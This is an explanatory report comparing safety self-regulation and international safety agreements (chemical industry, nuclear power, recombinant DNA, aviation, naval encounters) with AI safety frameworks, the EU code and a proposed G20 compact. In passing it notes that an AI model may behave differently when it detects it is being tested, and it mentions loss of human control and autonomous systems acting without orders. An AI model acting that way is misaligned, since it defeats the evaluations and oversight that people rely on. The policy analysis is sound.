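A *management standard* specifies what an organisation must do, such as looking for hazards, training staff and investigating leaks. It suits technology that changes fast, because a duty to look for hazards still applies to machines invented after the rule was written. It is also the easiest kind of standard to satisfy with paperwork alone. Britain uses a more demanding version for offshore oil, called the *safety case*. The operator has to identify the major hazards and show how it controls them, and the regulator can reject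 the argument.

For AI, a detailed design rule could be out of date within months, and a performance standard can fail if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. It probably makes sense to rely on a management standard for the company as a whole, add performance tests where good ones exist, and reserve design rules for things that change slowly, such as the physical security of data centres.

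### Why firms agree and why they cheat

In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, a precaution costs each firm $5 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.001. An accident costs the firm at fault $2 billion. It also costs every other firm $100 million, because customers, insurers and legislators turn against the whole industry.

A firm that acts alone spends $5 million to save 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million, so it declines. If all 100 firms take the precaution, each one also gains from the lower risk at the other 99, which is worth 99 × 0.001 × $100 million, or $9.9 million. Each firm is then $6.9 million a year better off, which is a good reason to agree on a standard. The trouble is that a firm can do better still by signing the agreement and ignoring it:

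| One firm's yearly gain | The other 99 comply | None of the others complies |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | $6.9 million | −$3 million |
| It does not | $9.9 million | $0 |

A firm saves $3 million by not complying, whatever the others do. If the industry catches a cheating firm only one year in ten, the penalty has to exceed $30 million to make cheating unprofitable. The agreement does not need every firm, because a group of 32 that actually complied would be slightly better off even if the other 68 benefited without complying.

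An accident at one firm can impose a financial cost on others in its industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent within five days. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1 percent. It became negligible after the American industry launched its safety programme, Responsible Care.

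Firms can reduce this shared cost by having fewer accidents or by persuading people to blame the industry less for each one. In the example, if advertising cut the cost to each bystander from $100 million to $30 million, the precaution would no longer pay even if every firm took it. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the public that the industry never has to pay for. A precaution that saves many lives may therefore lose the industry money overall, and self-policing will not then produce it.

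### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The industry needed better publicity, since the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s.

The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered subjects such as process safety, pollution, and emergency planning with neighbours, but let each firm choose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member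 described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never did so in the programme's first decade.

That quotation and the office paper come from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which tested whether the programme worked anyway. They compared toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In some of the calculations they improved more slowly, but this result was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully advertise a reduction even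 though the programme had little to do with it.

The record on accidents looks better than the record on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other firms, but perhaps only because firms with hazardous plants were more likely to join.

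The two economists looked for something that encouraged firms to join but did not directly affect their accident rate. Federal rules already forced some firms to cut certain air pollutants, so the programme's pollution code cost them little extra. The economists used this difference in cost to estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

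The larger figure is hard to accept in full. According to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, it implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other firms. It is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The smaller figure would still be a cut of around 30 percent, which is respectable for a programme with so little enforcement.

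Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also explain why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents saves a firm liability and insurance costs, and often requires little more than senior managers' attention. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment and may earn the firm nothing. If they are right, a voluntary code can get firms to take precautions that nearly pay for themselves, but not ones like the $5 million precaution in the example.

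The association later added the outside checks that critics had asked for, and made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents at 1,136 plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no average effect on emissions either. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident data could miss a modest benefit.

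Barnett and King found that after 1989 an accident did less damage to other firms' share prices mainly if the firm at fault belonged to Responsible Care. Members had given thousands of plant tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising. This publicity may have reassured investors more than safer plants did. If so, the programme weakened the fear that had led firms to create it.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

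After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. Its first chairman said they did so because "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," meaning that an accident at one utility could harm them all.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where it also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not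 want plants to settle for ticking boxes.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each nuclear site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, at a private meeting, INPO's president told the utilities' chief executives every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and most of the others got a 2. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

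Bad grades also cost utilities money, because the mutual company that insures their plants against damage, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had tried. In 2011 the insurer could look at the grades but not keep copies. It now receives the evaluation reports as well, according to INPO's section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Insurers of AI have no comparable grades or reports.

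INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO found the company's answers unsatisfactory and sent more inspectors and more letters. The NRC then ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO has also committed to ensuring that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report.

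American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation doses for workers. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. The statistical evidence on INPO is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, even though INPO's methods look far more convincing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting too gently and questioned its dependence on industry money. Outsiders cannot easily check these criticisms because INPO keeps its reports confidential.

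### Why INPO had more power

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 varied chemical firms | Every US nuclear utility |
| Who checked | The firm itself | INPO staff and people from other utilities |
| Who learned of poor results | The trade association | Other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator |
| What a poor performer risked | Embarrassment and, in theory, expulsion | Embarrassment, higher premiums and, through the regulator, a shutdown |

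King and Lenox attribute the difference mainly to enforceable sanctions and the NRC, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility has little to lose by lending good engineers to a neighbour it barely competes with.

Safety also saves more money in the nuclear industry. An INPO executive told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In the example, a firm would need no agreement to take the precaution if it saved the firm $5 million instead of $2 million. The shared cost was probably larger too, since Three Mile Island damaged the prospects of every reactor in the country.

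These advantages reinforced one another, so copying only one may not achieve much. Responsible Care added independent checks in 2005, but it still had many different kinds of members and no equivalent of a regulator ready to act on bad grades.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Scientists can also suffer for one another's mistakes. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one species into that of another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire toxin genes or genes from a cancer virus. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work.

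Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the safest experiments. Riskier ones required special rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists agreed to postpone some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. The rules for laboratory rooms were design standards, while weakened bacteria had to meet a performance standard. Tests had to show that the spliced DNA would survive outside the laboratory in fewer than one in 100 million cells. Institutions set up biosafety committees. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, which was a stronger sanction than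 any in Responsible Care.

Researchers were still tempted to cut corners. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, as evidence accumulated that most of these experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. No known epidemic has resulted from the experiments, but this does not show that the guidelines prevented one, because the original fears were probably exaggerated. Still, the scientists started with strict rules and loosened them as they learned more, which is safer than waiting for an accident before tightening them.

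The agreement left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which the organisers had kept off the agenda. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none. The guidelines also covered only spliced DNA, so they would not have applied to a laboratory growing large amounts of a dangerous natural virus, as Merial later did at Pirbright.

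The public had almost no part in the discussion either. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments at its universities while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel let the work go ahead. The city then made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone within its limits, including companies, which the scientists had left uncovered.

### AI companies' safety frameworks

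The safety frameworks that AI companies publish borrow Asilomar's main idea by requiring stricter safeguards if tests show that a model has more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

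These are management standards in which each developer chooses its own limits. They influence some decisions. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons.

The most burdensome promises have been the least durable, as the weakened commitments to pause development show. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As with the 100 firms, a developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden, while the others get much of the benefit.

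California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but its penalties are tiny compared with the value of releasing a leading model first.

Frontier AI developers are few, which should make it easier for them to watch one another, as the nuclear utilities do. But they compete much harder, they have more secrets to protect, and nobody reads out their grades in front of their rivals. In a small industry, each firm's precautions also benefit fewer other firms. With five firms instead of 100, and the other figures unchanged, the precaution would pay only if each firm lost more than $750 million from an accident at another. A government shutdown of the whole industry would cost the largest developers far more than that, so their executives have a reason to agree on strict rules if they expect a disaster to lead to a shutdown.

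### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a regulator that can impose large fines, unlike most of the companies' own frameworks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but does not specify most of the method. Independent experts drafted the code to fill this gap and published the final version in July 2025, after comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups.

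Under the safety chapter, developers should decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must then test for at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They should also use outside evaluators in most cases, send a report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release, and report serious incidents.

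A company that declines to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2026 the act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, which is €900 million for a company with revenue of €30 billion. A one in ten chance of a fine that large would cost the company €90 million on average, which would justify many precautions.

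The code is therefore a more serious standard than the frameworks it builds on. Its weakness is that developers still propose their own limits, and the AI Office has to judge them largely from documents the developers supply, whereas INPO sends experienced operators to watch a plant for two weeks. The Commission has also had the power to fine for only a few months, and developers will not fear fines for long if it never imposes any.

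### Whether negotiators weaken the rules

People who will have to pay for a rule have a reason to weaken it while they help to write it, and this may have happened with the EU code. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the final version leaves that risk off the compulsory list. The companies were not necessarily responsible, since the drafters may have had good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes.

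The history of trade associations gives more grounds for suspicion. King and Lenox note that the body behind Responsible Care originally existed to protect its members from harmful regulation. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to found its own version of INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

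A weak standard does the most damage when it takes the place of a law. American power companies opposed federal rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency then held off on regulating. In 2008 an earth dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash and water.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that an industry can hold itself to strict safety standards. It does not lobby, and its standards often go beyond federal requirements. Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A utility that could lose its business because of another company's accident has good reason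 to want strict rules for everyone. INPO can also pay industry salaries for expertise that a government agency may struggle to afford.

Standards that firms negotiate among themselves are often weak, but not always. They are most likely to be weak when an accident at one firm does little harm to the others, when better publicity can reduce that harm, or when the firms hope their standard will keep the government from regulating them. Negotiators who expect a regulator to step in if they fail have less to gain from a weak standard.

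Even INPO could lose this advantage. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less, and that Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

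## Safety agreements between states, including rivals

American nuclear utilities take the safety grades their industry gives them seriously partly because a regulator can shut them down. No regulator has that power over governments, so when a state ignores a safety agreement, the others can only complain, withhold something it wants, or put up with it. Governments have still signed many such agreements, some with rivals they were preparing to fight.

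### Why a state might help its enemy

A country hit by a missile launched by mistake may retaliate before it learns that the launch was accidental. In the early 1960s the United States therefore gave the Soviet Union basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), both sides clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

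More complicated safety devices are harder for states to share, because technical help then requires engineers to work side by side, and each government risks exposing how its weapons work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) takes this lesson from Ding's 2024 study of successful and failed American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China.

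A government may also see a net benefit in an enemy's accident and choose not to help prevent it. Suppose a reactor accident would cost a country $100 billion and its rival next door $10 billion in fallout. If the rival's government values each dollar its enemy loses at 20 cents to itself, it would see a $20 billion benefit in the accident, which exceeds its own $10 billion loss, and it would withhold safety advice. Rivals cooperate most readily on accidents that spread or that look like attacks.

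Helping another state make its weapons safer can increase the danger by making those weapons more usable. Suppose a country has 100 missiles ready to fire, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accidental launch, or about 1 in 1,000 for the whole force. A better lock halves the chance for each missile. If its leaders then feel safe enough to keep 300 missiles ready, the total risk rises to 1.5 in 1,000. The lock reduces the total risk only if the country keeps fewer than 200 missiles ready.

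AI has a similar problem, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Joint work could also leak secrets or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on shared protocols and on ways to verify agreements more suitable for cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests a more cautious approach, in which the United States might avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss incident reporting and risk management instead.

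### The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that asked for very little technical cooperation. The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), contains four main duties:

- Each side maintains its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, improving them "as it deems necessary".
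- Each immediately reports any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The side that owns the weapon tries to disarm or destroy it.
- Each immediately reports unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could lead to war.
- Each gives advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

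Under the agreement, the two governments send urgent messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Neither side may inspect the other's weapons, and there are no penalties. The agreement relies on self-interest, since a government whose missile has gone astray badly needs the other side to know that it was an accident. An attacker would also claim that a launch was an accident, so destroying the missile in flight would be far more convincing than a message.

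No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident even before the 1971 agreement, so the lack of such accidents since then is weak evidence that it works. Two false alarms are more informative. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack, and within a week the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to President Carter to complain. In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty judged it a false alarm, and the incident became public only in the 1990s. The third duty arguably covered both cases. But a government that has just discovered a fault in its own warning system will be reluctant to tell its enemy, and it has little to gain from doing so once the alarm has passed.

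A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

The hotline itself has been more obviously useful. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts that the United States used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet movements, and that it was used again during the 1973 war. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, President Obama also used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against disrupting the American election with hackers.

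### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another and their aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main motive. Large fleets were now meeting far from home, and a Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders worried about the judgement of their young captains. Each side also had spy ships and aircraft that the other could harass. Relations overall were improving too.

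*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the rules that the U.S. and Soviet navies agreed in 1972. Ships must keep clear of one another and must not simulate attacks, hinder a carrier that is launching aircraft, or shine lights on another ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances, which would have made violations easier to prove, but the United States refused. The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines (*Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*).

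Complaints go through the naval attachés in each capital, and officers from both navies meet every year to review what happened. No outsider judges who was right. Before the first review, the American admiral John Weinel told his delegation to take no interest in secrets, accept that the Russians might be right, and be completely honest with them (Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

Within two years, according to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40. The drop alone is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because relations were already warming, and incidents had fallen sharply in late 1968 and 1969 without an agreement before rising again. The record after relations soured is better evidence.

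In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations of the IncSea agreement around one ship, the USS Harlan County. The US Navy wanted the option of postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans flew to Moscow, discussed the incidents, and skipped the lavish parties. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships at the recovery site. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said the same year that after the Soviets complained, the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

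The agreement works less well when one side creates danger on purpose. In February 2017, while the annual reviews were still taking place, a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots, the U.S. Naval Institute reports. The pilot was presumably sending a message and already knew the pass was dangerous, so a meeting about safe flying would not have told him anything new.

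Redden and Saunders conclude that the existing rules could have prevented the dangerous encounters between Chinese and American forces from 2001 to 2009, including a collision that killed a Chinese pilot. In their view, China sometimes broke the rules to make American surveillance riskier, so that it would stop. Pedrozo adds that much of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not bind. The two militaries still hold talks, and China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they met in Shanghai in November to review their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

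### The nuclear conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening.

Only five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which took effect a month later. A country that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that may be physically affected, saying what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply information that helps them limit the harm. The duty applies when radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, and it covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", according to the United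 Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Reporting is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

Hiding a nuclear accident is risky because neighbouring countries can detect the fallout, but detection does not force a state to admit the accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country ever reported one. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to threaten health, so any government could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report them.

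The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, is meant to prevent accidents. Its preamble leaves each state responsible for the safety of the nuclear plants under its jurisdiction. Every three years, members write reports on their civilian power reactors, question one another in writing and meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The reviewers work from documents, whereas American utilities send inspectors to one another's plants. The debates are confidential, and the members cannot fine a country or close its reactors.

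Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must produce a report and face questions from foreign experts, which may help a safety official who is losing an argument at home. But this process can achieve little, as happened in Japan. The convention requires countries to keep the nuclear regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, yet Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted it. Japan kept this arrangement through repeated reviews and changed it only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster.

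Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to prevent long-term contamination around old reactors as well as new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

### Aviation audits that can cost an airline its routes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its member states' safety oversight under a compulsory programme since 1999. The auditors check whether each government, rather than individual airlines, has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, a sound way of licensing pilots and airlines, and a record of correcting the faults it finds. If a government creates an immediate risk by letting an airline fly without meeting ICAO's minimum standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and publish it if the government does not fix the problem.

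ICAO cannot ground airlines, but the 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise one another's licences and airworthiness certificates only if those meet ICAO's minimum standards. A bad ICAO audit therefore gives other governments a reason and a legal basis to keep a country's airlines out.

In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers. The United States ran its own assessment and downgraded Thailand that December, which barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

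The threat works because airlines need permission to land in other countries. Airlines also lose money because of their government's failings, so they lobby for better regulation. A reactor does not need foreign permission to run, so the members of the nuclear convention have nothing comparable to withhold.

Even so, an audit of a government's system can miss a failure inside it. The United States scored well with ICAO, yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other governments would also find it much harder to shut out American airlines than Thai ones. The audits cover only civil aviation, and Redden and Saunders point out that ICAO has no rules for encounters between the military aircraft of different countries.

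### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over the southern suburbs. At least 66 people died. According to Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter, nobody recorded the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

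Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned biological weapons since 1975, so an honest accident report would have meant admitting to a banned weapons program. Local doctors had to work out for themselves what they were treating, and an autopsy pointed to anthrax only about eight days after the release. People continued to fall ill for weeks, and early antibiotics could have saved some of them.

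When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on 2 April. Animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line.

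None of the mechanisms above would have helped much. An annual review requires both sides to admit that what is being reviewed exists. Immunity for honest reporting works for pilots, but here it would have meant an amnesty for a secret weapons programme, and the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the programme to claim it.

A government may be more willing to report harm if it doesn't have to disclose the cause. The World Health Organization's rules, revised in 2005, require states to report outbreaks that could become international emergencies, whatever their origin, within 24 hours of assessing them. The organisation can also follow up reports from other sources. A government in the Soviet position could say that people had inhaled anthrax and needed antibiotics, without saying how it was released. It might still prefer silence, because inhaled anthrax is so rare that reporting it would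 prompt questions about the source.

### The Manchester Compact and AI

Governments have agreed on much less about AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 they declared that many of its risks need international cooperation, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported the plan in September, and on 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

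- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this effort ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.

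| Agreement | Main duty | Who checks | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 accidents agreement | Report nuclear incidents that could start a war | Nobody | A fatal misunderstanding |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Avoid dangerous manoeuvres | The two navies | Complaints, and similar treatment in return |
| 1986 notification convention | Report accidents whose fallout may cross borders | In effect, neighbours with radiation monitors | Embarrassment |
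| 1994 nuclear safety convention | Meet general safety duties and report on them | Other members, from documents | Confidential criticism |
| ICAO audits | Supervise civil aviation to a common standard | ICAO's auditors | Lost air routes |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Keep control of AI, report incidents, allow checks | Independent experts | Not announced |

The second guardrail resembles the 1986 convention, but AI accidents do not give off radiation that neighbouring states can detect. As with California's SB 53, a reporting duty would therefore need support from auditors and whistleblowers, and a definition of an incident that includes near misses.

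Independent audits of how countries supervise AI developers could follow ICAO's example. Governments could agree to admit foreign AI models to their markets only if the developer's home country supervises it properly, so that failing an audit would have commercial consequences. This could work for models that companies sell abroad, but it would do less about models that a company uses only internally, which, like reactors and unlike airliners, can operate without access to foreign markets. Small countries would also hesitate to shut out the leading American or Chinese systems.

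ICAO also had decades of rules about aircraft and pilots before its compulsory audits began, but AI auditors still lack an agreed standard. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

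Military AI is the most likely gap in a G20 agreement. The nuclear safety convention and ICAO's audits both leave out the armed forces, and a G20 agreement that tried to include them would probably lose the countries that matter most. Yet secret military programmes could produce some of the worst losses of control, a danger Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has described. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement is a better model for military AI because it regulated encounters between the two navies without requiring either to reveal how its ships worked. An AI version might commit rival militaries to tell each other quickly when an autonomous system has acted without orders, and to meet every year to discuss cases that went wrong.

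Such meetings depend on people who already know each other. RAND draws this lesson from the history of nuclear locks, where earlier contact between experts made later cooperation possible. Contact between American and Chinese experts is declining. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has derailed official talks on nuclear security. In July, NTI brought experts from the two countries together near Beijing, at a centre their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

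## Whether success against small accidents carries over to catastrophes

The studies of audits, inspections and industry codes measured pollution, injuries and fairly small accidents, but none measured an effect on catastrophes. People who recommend these tools against catastrophes are therefore inferring that because audits and reporting reduce common accidents, they will also reduce very large ones.

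Whether fewer small accidents will mean fewer catastrophes depends on how small failures lead to large ones. The yearly number of catastrophes is the number of smaller failures that could start one, multiplied by the share of them that escalate. If an industry has 1,000 serious leaks a year and 1 in 10,000 escalates, it will have a catastrophe every ten years on average. Audits that cut the leaks by 30 percent would lengthen the average gap to about fourteen years, as long as the remaining leaks are no more likely to escalate. But audits may mostly reduce accidents that could never have started a catastrophe, such as falls from ladders. A plant's leaks can also become less frequent but more likely to escalate if its alarms and relief systems deteriorate.

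### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every plant in an industry has the same small chance r of a catastrophe each year. The chance of seeing none in n plant-years is about e^(−rn), which is about 5 percent when rn equals 3. So after n plant-years without a catastrophe, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that r is below about 3/n.

America's 95 reactors would have to run for 316 years without a catastrophe before their record alone could show that the yearly chance of one at each reactor is below 1 in 10,000. If ten AI developers go five years without a catastrophe, their record shows only that the yearly chance for each is below 6 percent. Even that assumes the technology stays the same, and AI models change every few months.

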